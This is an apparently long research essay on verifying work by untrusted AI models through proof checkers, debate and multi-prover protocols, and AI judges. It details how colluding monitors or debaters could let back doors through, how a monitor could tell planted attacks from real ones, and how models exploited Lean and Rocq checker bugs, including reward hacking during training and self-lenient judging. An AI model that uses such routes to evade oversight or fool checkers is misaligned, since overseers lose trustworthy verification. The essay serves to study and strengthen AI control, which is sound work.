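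A proof assistant meets the *de Bruijn criterion* if it stores the complete low-level proof so that a small independent program can check it. Coq meets this criterion. Paulson distinguishes the stored proof, which spells out every use of a logical rule, from the script that the user writes. The checker uses only the stored proof. People who completely distrust the supplier of a proof can write their own checker, and then they need to trust only that program and the logic.

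In 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner was using a proof assistant at Stanford whose stored proofs took up too much memory. It ran on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard their proofs. The program then needed another way to guarantee that each theorem had been proved.

Milner's solution, now known as the *LCF architecture*, was to make "theorem" a protected type of data. The only theorems available at the start are axioms, and the only operations that produce new ones are the rules of inference. For example, one operation takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Other parts of the program can call this operation, but the programming language does not let them write down "B" and label it a theorem. Isabelle works this way.

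An LCF system stores no proof for a sceptic to check afterwards, so the sceptic has to trust the protected module and the programming language that protects it. For work by an untrusted AI, a stored proof seems safer, because overseers can check it on a different machine with a checker that a different team wrote. In an LCF system they can rerun the script, but the same module checks the steps again and gives the same result.

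Paulson suspects that it is "paranoia" to harden a proof assistant against deliberate misconduct, such as a contractor tampering with how formulas appear on the screen. That view is reasonable for mathematicians who check their own work, but less so when the prover is an AI model whose intentions nobody has established. Computer security researchers were already designing for a hostile prover twenty years before Paulson's remark.

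### A checker of 2,668 lines

In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) wanted to find out how small a useful checker could be. They built theirs for proof-carrying code, George Necula's scheme for running programs from untrusted suppliers. The recipient runs a program only if it comes with a valid proof of safety, and does not have to know who the supplier is or how they found the proof.

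In Necula's early systems, the recipient had to trust a set of typing rules whose soundness had been proved only informally. Appel and colleagues removed the need to trust such rules by starting from a description of the processor itself, a Sparc chip. The description defines how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. It gives no next state for an illegal instruction or an attempt to read from a forbidden address. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a next state, wherever in memory the recipient loads it. Any instruction missing from the description counts as illegal, so an omission makes the checker reject more programs but does not endanger the recipient.

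The parts that the recipient has to trust come to 2,668 lines:

| Part | Lines |
|---|---|
| Axioms and definitions of logic and arithmetic | 295 |
| Description of the Sparc's instructions | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | 105 |
| Program code that reads the axioms and definitions | 428 |
| Program code that checks the proof | 278 |
| Other program code | 97 |

The supplier contributes only the program and the proof. If it could also add axioms or choose the statement to be proved, it could add an axiom that proves everything, or prove something true but irrelevant. The supplier can safely provide the lemmas inside the proof, because the checker checks each one before using it. The team's sample proof ran to 287,285 lines, over a hundred times the length of everything the recipient has to trust. Checking it took about ten seconds on a 1 GHz PC.

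A small checker is valuable because longer programs tend to contain more mistakes. The first web browsers that could run Java programs, which also had to screen code from strangers, averaged one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, the trusted parts of several Java systems, which ranged from 50,000 to 200,000 lines, would contain between 17 and 67 such bugs, while the 2,668-line checker would contain about one. These figures are rough because the rate comes from a different kind of software, but they suggest that even the checker may contain a mistake. It is, however, short enough for a careful person to read in full.

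Appel and colleagues argue that an adversary can study a checker and its compiler, then design a false proof that triggers a compiler bug and makes the checker accept it, though a bug may be unlikely to have this effect by accident. For this reason their program uses no library functions and makes only two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit.

### What other arrangements have to assume

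Complexity theorists have designed several ways for a weak verifier to learn something from powerful parties it does not trust. A written proof requires the least from those parties. *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols* describes the verifier of such a proof as one that may only listen, and may not ask questions or toss coins. Even if all the provers work together on the text, the checker accepts it only if it is valid.

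In refereed delegation, a client with a weak computer gives the same computation to several servers. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a protocol that guarantees the client the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest. If two servers disagree about a computation of a million steps, the client can find the first step on which they differ with about 20 questions, since each question halves the range. The client then carries out that step itself and sees which server is wrong. If all the servers agree on the same wrong answer, the client accepts it. Running several copies of one model as the servers would therefore add little protection, because copies that share an aim are likely to be honest or dishonest together.

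*Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) allows two provers with unlimited computing power to collude by agreeing on a strategy in advance, but they cannot communicate once the verifier starts asking questions. The paper compares them to two suspects who have prepared a joint alibi and now sit in separate rooms. If the claim is false, no pair of provers can make the verifier accept it with probability greater than one third.

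One part of their protocol shows how much it depends on keeping the provers separate. The provers must commit to a secret bit m, either 0 or 1, and reveal it later without changing it. They share a secret number r, which is 0, 1 or 2. The verifier tosses a coin to choose c, either 0 or 1, and tells only the first prover the result. If c = 0, the first prover replies with r + m, where 3 counts as 0. If c = 1, it does the same but first changes an r of 1 to 2 or an r of 2 to 1, leaving 0 as it is. Later the second prover reveals r, and the verifier works out m.

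Suppose m = 0 and r = 1, and the second prover tries to make the verifier read m = 1. The first prover has replied 1 if c = 0, and 2 if c = 1. The second prover therefore has to claim that r was 0 if c = 0, and that r was 2 if c = 1. If it doesn't know c, it has to guess, and it is right half the time. A wrong guess gives the verifier a value of 2, which is not a bit. If the provers have to commit to the same bit 20 times, the deception succeeds about once in a million attempts. But if the first prover can leak c to the second, which takes only one bit per commitment, the deception always works.

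The provers may plan together beforehand, so a focal point gives them no further advantage. The assumption that they cannot communicate during questioning depends on how the models are connected, not on what they intend, so overseers can at least try to enforce it. They would have to close every channel between the two models, including shared storage and the timing of answers.

Debate relies on opposed interests. In the game that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose in *AI safety via debate*, two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making statements to convince a human judge, and only one can win. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies a version with a formal verifier as the judge. If the verifier accepts the first debater's claim with probability p, that debater receives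 p and the second receives 1 − p. In this version, the debater with the correct answer has a strategy that earns it the larger expected payoff whatever its opponent does.

If the claim is false, the guarantee holds only if the second debater uses that strategy. A second debater that shares the first's aim can leave the lie unanswered instead. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so if the debaters act for their joint benefit, their total is the same whoever wins. They can then choose the winner to serve any other aim they share, such as getting a back door onto the server.

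Under these stronger assumptions, debate might settle questions whose proofs would be too long for a proof checker to read. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) recounts an analogy that Irving and colleagues drew between debate and PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly a huge amount of time. Computer scientists generally believe that some of these problems have no short written proofs. Refereed delegation can also be quite practical. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) describes a prototype called Quin that handles Windows programs on commercial cloud servers. But if the only capable models available are copies of the policy, overseers have little basis for assuming that one of them is honest or that two of them are opposed.

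### What the claim covers

The claim that a proof checker cannot collude is about the mathematical function check(F, P). A bug in the program that is supposed to compute this function can make it accept a text that is not a proof. Kang and Kim point out that the program's soundness is itself a claim about every possible input, and that nobody has a certificate of it for the current Lean kernel.

If an untrusted model writes the checker, a flaw in it may be deliberate. The program might accept any proof that contains a certain marker, which a copy of the model would include. A proof that the program is sound would rule this out, but another checker has to check that proof, so at some point people have to read a checker's code. Appel and colleagues considered such a proof for their own checker and concluded that it would have to rely on a larger trusted base than the one it was meant to justify.

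The compiler that turns the checker into machine code could also be faulty or insert a back door. One precaution is to build the checker with several different compilers and run every version on the same proof. Appel and colleagues suggest another precaution, reading the compiled program. Their checker compiles to about 3,900 machine instructions, so this would be tedious but possible.

Users also have to trust the logic. Kang and Kim show that, for a safety claim, it only has to be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose the logic proved that the function never grants a forbidden request, but the function does grant one. Running the function on that request is a finite calculation, and the logic can prove the result of any such calculation, so it would prove both the claim and its negation. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent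 logic with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so users have to accept its consistency on other grounds.

The checker also cannot determine whether the statement means what its users intended. In the checker for Sparc programs, the axioms and definitions take up more than twice as many lines as the checker's own code. Appel and colleagues could test that code by running the same proofs through Twelf, the larger system they used to write them, but they had no second version of the axioms and definitions to compare with the first.

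## Experiments on AI models as judges

Nobody has proved what a low suspicion score implies, so overseers need experiments to learn how far they can rely on one. Most of these experiments use answers, code or proofs whose correctness the researchers already know, and count how often a model approves incorrect work. Shared error, collusion and *bias* can all cause such mistakes. A biased judge does not aim to let bad work through, but rates some work more favourably than it deserves because of who wrote it or how it appears in the conversation.

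### When two models give the same wrong answer

A second model is a useful check on the first if the two make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models do so, using answers from two public leaderboards. One, run by the company Hugging Face, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other, Stanford's Helm, had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

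Each Helm question has three wrong answers, so two models that both picked a wrong answer at random would agree a third of the time. The average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Pairs of models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, both missed about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of those. Choosing a monitor from a different developer may therefore provide less variety than overseers expect.

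Random choice is a low standard of comparison because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. For example, two students who both forget a minus sign may give the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models had missed. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question, all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, and on six others, 36 did. Agreement this strong might even mean that the answer key is wrong.

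*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline, estimating from the other models how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway. Its basic measure is also closer to what overseers need. It runs each model several times, takes all pairings of runs in which at least one model is wrong, and calculates the share in which both give the same wrong answer. For four example pairs of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, this share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. If overseers treated any disagreement between the two models as an alarm, they would miss about one in fifty of these cases with the pair at 2.1% and nearly half with the pair at 46.5%.

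All of this is shared error. The models answered separately, and none of them had anything to gain from another model's mistake.

### Judges that favour similar models

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. A measure of similarity has to remove this effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an existing measure called error consistency:

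k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which the two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Suppose a policy and its monitor are each right 90% of the time. Then c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If c_obs is 0.91, k is 0.5, and both models are wrong on 5.5% of the questions, compared with 1% if their mistakes were independent. The monitor is therefore wrong on 55% of the questions that the policy gets wrong, although it is 90% accurate overall.

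Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each option. They then had nine models judge the work of 39 others on 8,707 questions. Each of the 39 answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges saw only the free-form answers, without the correct solutions, and had to mark each one right or wrong.

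Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model passed 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). The models most similar to a judge might also be more accurate, so the researchers controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score then fell from an average of 0.84 to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine judges.

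A judge without the correct solution has to rely on what it believes, so it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Calling this "favour" may therefore be misleading. Kim and colleagues found the same mechanism on Helm. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, and understated that of stronger models because it could not credit right answers to questions it got wrong. The evidence again points mainly to shared error, perhaps with some bias toward a familiar style.

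The judges in Goel and colleagues' experiment were open models from 2024, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and this trend may matter more. It makes choosing a monitor for the server's access-control function harder. An older model is less likely to share the policy's assumptions about headers, but it is also less likely to follow code spread over three files.

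### Leniency toward a model's own work

Several studies have found that models prefer their own answers when choosing among alternatives. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to its preference for that text. Wataoka and colleagues offered the simpler explanation that models give higher scores to text they find predictable. A model's own text is predictable to it because it generates text by picking likely words.

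A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, so these results alone do not show that the judge is unfair. To test this, Chen and colleagues used questions with verifiable answers in 2025. They found that self-preference caused a disproportionate share of misjudgments where the model's own answer was wrong, and better quality cannot explain a preference for a wrong answer.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes ProofGrader, a grader of mathematical proofs that runs on OpenAI's model o3 and shows a related pattern. It misgraded 28.9% of the solutions that o3 had written, compared with 23.3% and 16.9% for the other two groups of solutions. This may be bias, but it could also be shared error, since a grader that runs on o3 will have trouble detecting o3's mistakes. Across all solutions, ProofGrader gave too much credit about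 as often as too little.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, control for the quality of the work by keeping it the same and changing only where it appears. In their baseline, a user pastes a piece of code into a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In a second format, the code appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating. In a third, the model writes the code and rates it within one reply. The team tested ten models on coding, on computer tasks such as handling email, and on simpler questions.

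The coding tests used SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems with tests that show whether a solution works. Each judge's score was its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen working solution above a randomly chosen failing one. A perfect judge scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when it rated its own solutions in a new conversation, 0.92 when the solution appeared as its previous reply, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the solution in the same reply. It therefore ranked about 11 in 100 pairs wrongly when it did both in the same reply, compared with about 1 in 100 in a new conversation. The score fell mostly because GPT-5 gave failing solutions higher ratings.

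The effect also appeared in security decisions. The researchers hid comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that led models to produce insecure solutions. They kept only the cases in which a model had followed the comments. In one of these tests, a model was five times as likely to approve the insecure code when the conversation presented it as the model's own. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 when asked in a new conversation, but 0 when asked in the conversation where it had leaked the document. Changes that large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

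Changing whether the prompt attributed the code to the judge itself, to another model or to nobody typically moved the judge's ratings by less than half a point out of 10. More reasoning before the verdict did not reliably reduce the bias. The bias seems to depend both on where the work appears in the conversation and on something in the work that the model recognises as its own.

That second factor matters for testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated solutions from GPT-5, it scored 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as its own. A developer who tested this monitor only on another model's code would conclude that the format was harmless. The pattern did not hold on a set of 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails. There, the judges rated risks lower when the action appeared to be their own, although none of them had produced it.

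This is bias, and overseers can easily avoid it by giving the work to the monitor in a new conversation, as they would anyway if the monitor is a separate copy of the policy. They may be tempted to ask a follow-up question instead, because the model can then reuse computation it has already done. Overseers who do so should be careful with planted attacks. A monitor could catch all 300 attacks that people had written and still miss some that it wrote itself, even if it never recognised that it was being tested.

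Khullar and colleagues think the models in their experiments were very unlikely to be scheming. They conclude that ruling out deliberate deception does not rule out failures that look like collusion. So a monitor that passes its own bad work is not necessarily colluding.

### Coordination without an instruction to collude

Market simulations can test whether models coordinate without being asked to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms over many rounds. Each model could see earlier prices and was told to earn as much as possible for its own firm. The instructions did not mention collusion, but prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the instructions' wording affected how high prices went. Prices seemed to stay high partly because the models avoided cuts that might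 start a price war.

Economists call this tacit collusion. It differs in two ways from a monitor's approval of a back door. First, the pricing models interact repeatedly, so each can respond to a price cut in the next round, whereas a monitor may see a single function and never learn what the policy did next. Second, high prices serve the instructions each pricing model received, but a monitor that knowingly approves a back door acts against its instructions and would need an aim of its own to do so.

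The experiments therefore show that models can coordinate without messages, which is one of the conditions for a monitor to collude. They do not show that the models share an aim, which collusion also requires. Models have also coordinated in tests where they played the roles of policy and monitor. Those tests, too, are evidence that models can coordinate, but they leave open whether models would do so unprompted.

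### Recognising a test

A colluding monitor also has to distinguish real attacks from planted ones. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets as tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an AUROC of 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case. The human comparison group reached 0.92.

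Planted attacks can still be useful against a monitor that distinguishes tests from real cases with an AUROC of 0.83. Suppose the monitor's scores for tests and for real cases follow two bell curves of equal width. If it mistakes 1% of tests for real cases, it correctly identifies about 16% of real cases and has only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without making that mistake.

A more cautious monitor might have a mistake rate of 0.1%. Its chance of making no mistakes in 300 tests rises to 74%, but it can then recognise only about 4% of real attacks. If the monitor matched the human score of 0.92, it could recognise about 37% of real attacks at the 1% mistake rate.

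These figures are only a rough guide to untrusted monitoring. The transcripts in the study came from many kinds of task, and a monitor might find planted back doors easier or harder to recognise than ordinary test questions. Models have also become much more capable since 2025. Overseers would need to repeat the measurement with their own planted attacks and their own monitor, and a colluding monitor would have a reason to do badly on it.

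Airports have a similar problem with human screeners. Real bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener may work for years without seeing one. Software therefore inserts pictures of weapons and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, a method known as *threat image projection*. When a screener marks a suspected threat, the software reveals whether it was fictional. This keeps screeners alert and lets supervisors measure their detection rate.

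If an inserted picture has unusually sharp edges, or a gun seems to pass through a shoe, screeners can learn to look for those signs. Their detection rate then partly measures how well they spot insertions rather than real guns. Screeners don't want to let a weapon through, so the result is an inflated score, but a monitor that wanted to collude could use the same signs to decide which attacks to let through.

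Collusion requires the ability to recognise a test, though recognising one is not in itself an error, a bias or collusion. The experiments suggest that models have this ability to a useful but imperfect degree.

### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Mathematics allows the closest comparison between the two ways of checking, because a model can write a proof in ordinary language for another model to grade or in a formal language for a proof checker to verify.

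In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models as judges of olympiad-level mathematical proofs. AI models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them from 0 to 7. For two of the three datasets, the researchers counted only a 7 as correct. The judges saw no reference solution. On the largest dataset, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort accepted 5% of the flawed proofs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with low effort accepted 14%. Across the three datasets, the smaller open models accepted flawed proofs an average of 13 percentage points more often.

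A judge that passes 5% of flawed proofs may be good enough for a homework assistant, but it is less reassuring if the policy can try again. With 20 different flawed proofs and independent verdicts, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. In practice the verdicts would not be fully independent, so the chance could be lower, but a policy could also learn which kinds of flaw the judge tends to overlook. The proofs in this study contained ordinary mistakes, not ones designed to mislead the judge.

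Two failures were common in all the models. Sometimes the judge repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, like the monitor that shares the policy's assumption about headers. In other cases the judge supplied an essential argument that the proof had left out, then approved the proof as if the argument had been there, which is dangerous in a monitor.

One stricter prompt, which demanded a step-by-step check, brought the acceptance of flawed proofs close to zero for most models. It also made them reject many correct proofs, and GPT-5.2's overall accuracy fell by 27 percentage points. A more successful method used 12 queries with eight different prompts and accepted a proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. With this method, an open model with 120 billion parameters accepted 14% of flawed proofs and rejected 14% of correct ones. Repeating one prompt 12 times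 worked less well because the verdicts were too closely correlated.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test with planted attacks in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted subtle errors, such as a lemma used without justification, to produce 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions. They intended each error to lose a certain number of points. The table compares two human experts with four models that had the reference solution and the marking scheme. Agreement is 1 if all the grades match and 0 if they match no better than chance, and larger differences between grades reduce it more.

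| Grader | Agreement | Average excess over the expert grade (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.76 | within 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | −0.69 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | +1.35 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | +1.73 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | +2.24 |

Three of the four models were too generous by more than a point. Without the reference solution and the marking scheme, none of the models the team tested scored above 0.53 for agreement. Monitors of AI-written code normally work under this harder condition, since nobody has a correct version of the function to compare with.

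A grader can look much better when researchers report averages. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on 840 solutions by 14 models. The models' average grades from the two had a correlation of 0.96 for basic problems and 0.93 for advanced ones. The paper still recommends that humans check individual grades. Grades that are too high and grades that are too low cancel out in the averages used to rank models. But an overseer has to decide about one piece of work at a time, so a monitor that approves a flawed function does not make up for it by being too strict with another.

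Mathematicians who use AI judges on open problems therefore tend to treat them as a filter. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Jin and colleagues (2026) applied Google's Gemini to 700 conjectures listed as open in a database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Gemini's own checks narrowed down the candidates, and human experts then judged whether the remaining ones were correct and new. Of the 13 conjectures the project addressed, five had apparently new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature.

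The false acceptances in these studies come from both shared error and a bias toward leniency. None of the studies gave the grader an incentive to pass a flawed proof, so their rates are for graders that were trying to grade correctly. A colluding grader could accept flawed proofs more often, on whichever proofs it chose.

### Formal proofs of the same kind of problem

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use the other method, a proof checker, for problems from the same database, which Bloom runs. They selected 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 and stated each one in Lean. An AI system has a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time to prove each conjecture or its negation.

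A program called Comparator, rather than a model or a person, checks the argument. It compiles the submission in an isolated environment and confirms that it proves exactly the trusted statement, with no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. It then reruns the whole proof through Lean's kernel, without relying on anything the AI's own copy of Lean reported. Comparator rejects the submission if the AI declares the conjecture as an axiom or changes a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial.

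A sound proof checker accepts no invalid proof, so its false-acceptance rate is zero and does not need to be estimated from a sample. This assumes that the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment work as intended, but real checkers have accepted invalid proofs.

The drawback is that few submissions pass. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other four systems solved none. The problems are hard, so the score does not show how much of the difficulty comes from Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a model may find a correct argument but fail to formalise it, often because Lean's mathematical library lacks a standard result that the argument uses.

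They contrast their benchmark with First Proof, a project whose problems mathematicians had already solved but not published. AI systems answered the problems in ordinary language, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions, two or three to each. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. The referees could ask for minor revisions where a proof checker would reject the proof. However, their verdicts were partly subjective, and experts would have to repeat the work for every new system. Because the referees were human and the problems were different, comparing the two projects does not show how much a proof checker improves on an AI judge.

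A formal check can reject correct mathematics because the model wrote it poorly in Lean. For *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra problems, experts examined attempts in which the model's informal argument was correct but its Lean proof failed. Poor command of Lean contributed to 70 of 71 such failures by DeepSeek-R1, and to 36 of 39 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model specialised in Lean. Newer models write better Lean.

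*LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them there. Of 137 proofs, 56 were fully correct, 57 contained an error and 24 were incomplete. The system rarely accepted a flawed or incomplete proof. But it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as wrong and four more as incomplete, so it misjudged more than a quarter of the correct proofs.

Part of the problem is the translation into Lean. According to *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), a system of this kind has to extract the answer, express it as a Lean statement, get Lean to accept the statement as well formed, and then find a proof. Any of these steps can fail even when the original answer is true. A successful proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement in Lean. If another model decides whether that statement matches the original, the check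 again relies on an AI judge, with error rates like those of other AI judges. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a model making this comparison was right for 84.5% of 1,487 statements.

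## Reported cases of proof checkers accepting false proofs

Soundness is a property of the mathematical function check(F, P), but users rely on the programs that compute it. In Lean, the *interface* translates what a person or a model has written into a low-level proof and displays the result. The kernel checks the low-level proof. A compiler has turned the kernel into machine code, and a runtime system manages its memory. Careful users also run the proof through an *external checker*, a separate program that repeats the kernel's work. The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold, including the operating system and the hardware.

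Between May 2025 and September 2026, people reported false proofs that got past each of these layers. Many of them derive *False*, a statement that has no valid proof in a consistent logic. Every statement follows from *False*, so a policy that can prove it can also "prove" that a function with the header flaw meets its specification.

### Theorems that never reached the kernel

In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model that writes proofs in Lean. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao et al., 2025) reported that the largest version proved 88.9% of the 244 test problems in MiniF2F, a set drawn largely from school competitions, and 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for university students. The model was trained by reinforcement learning. In each round it made 32 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 8,192 attempts in all, and an attempt earned a reward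 of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not. With that many attempts, the model could easily happen to write a text that Lean accepted for the wrong reason, and the training would then reward it for writing similar texts.

DeepSeek's model found a bug that made Lean appear to accept false proofs. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced three of the model's wrong solutions to a few lines that appear to prove False. In Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used, a search command that left a gap in a proof could combine with a second error so that Lean displayed neither the gap nor the error. The editor showed no warning and the project built successfully, even though Lean had abandoned the theorem before it reached the kernel.

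The interface layer failed. Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, argued in the same discussion that this was not a soundness bug, because nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else. Morrison added that anyone who runs an automatic grader should confirm that the theorem exists after Lean has processed the file.

Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted at least three invalid proofs, one for MiniF2F and two among the Putnam solutions of a smaller version of the model. Losing one MiniF2F problem would lower the MiniF2F score by about 0.4 percentage points. Rute also reviewed the checks that DeepSeek could have run. Listing the axioms the theorem used would have exposed the problem, because Lean would have reported that no such theorem existed. Running lean4checker, a tool that replays stored proofs through the kernel, would not have been enough by itself,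 because Lean had stored nothing for it to replay.

Lean had displayed the errors in the original example since version 4.13.0. Zhu found a variant that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed it within three days. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu later audited the model's published MiniF2F proofs in *ProofGate* and found that all 438 passed a kernel-level check. DeepSeek may have replaced the faulty proof by then.

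This is exploitation without a plan. Another participant in Rute's discussion expected every model trained this way to do the same. Developers would therefore benefit from using their strictest checker, even if it is slower, during training as well as when they report results.

### From careless proofs to hostile ones

Rute (2025) wrote in December that AI systems had rarely made a false proof look believable by exploiting Lean's quirks, which he said included true soundness bugs. A week later, Hanson (2026) posted a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*. It relied on a malformed number, whose representation in memory did not correspond to any natural number. The kernel, lean4checker and SafeVerify (a tool for vetting submitted proofs) all accepted the definition that contained this number.

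Hanson's file used *metaprograms*, which also matter in most of the later cases. These are programs inside a Lean file that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use them to automate tedious steps, but a metaprogram can also send the kernel data that the interface would never produce. Someone who builds an untrusted project therefore runs its author's code before the kernel has accepted or rejected any proof.

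*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of Lean's official manual, the Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It describes four checks of increasing strength. The first three are looking for blue check marks in the editor, listing the axioms the theorem depends on, and running lean4checker, which does not validate the format of the stored files it reads.

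The strongest is Comparator, the tool that Adamczewski and Bloom use for their benchmark. Metaprograms run only in its isolated environment. The proof leaves that environment as plain data. Comparator validates the data's format, and then a fresh copy of the kernel replays the proof. A metaprogram therefore cannot interfere with the program that makes the final check.

In March 2026, Stérin and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 derived False seven times in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. They also derived False in two unofficial Lean checkers, but not in Lean's official kernel. This is only weak evidence that Lean's kernel was safer, because the model worked from expert hints, and the hints for Rocq were more precise. By September, people using other models had found several soundness bugs in Lean's official kernel.

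### The Collatz "disproof"

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to reject stray variables in one kind of definition, and a metaprogram could use this to prove anything. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, the bug gave attackers nothing new, because it works only if the metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel, where there are already cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator runs the two in separate processes, so it was not affected.

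Three days later, on 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. Comparator would not have stopped this proof. The conjecture states that repeating a certain procedure on any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have tried to settle the conjecture for nearly a century.

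The proof had no gaps that Lean could report and used no additional axioms. Both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an external checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes long passages from the postmortem in which Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, gave the history. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of False and reported it. The developers posted a fix an hour later, and the corrected version, Lean 4.32.2, is dated the same day.

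The kernel's flaw concerned *inductive types*, kinds of data that a user defines by listing the ways to build them. A list, for example, is either empty or an item followed by another list. In a nested inductive type, the new type appears inside an existing one, as when a folder contains a list of folders. To process such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary one. If a parameter was not used in the data, it did not appear in the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked whether the expression supplied for it made sense.

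nanoda did check that expression. Its own flaw was in the handling of projections, operations that take one field out of a record, where it did not verify the name of the record's type. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's current version no longer had it, but Kumar's proof passed a version that was a week old. The proof worked because the expression that the kernel never inspected was one that the old nanoda mistakenly accepted.

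The two programs failed because of unrelated bugs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but warns that a single proof can exploit one flaw in the kernel and a different one in the external checker. It also confirms that the kernel bug worked against Comparator, which replayed proofs only through the official kernel when the manual described it.

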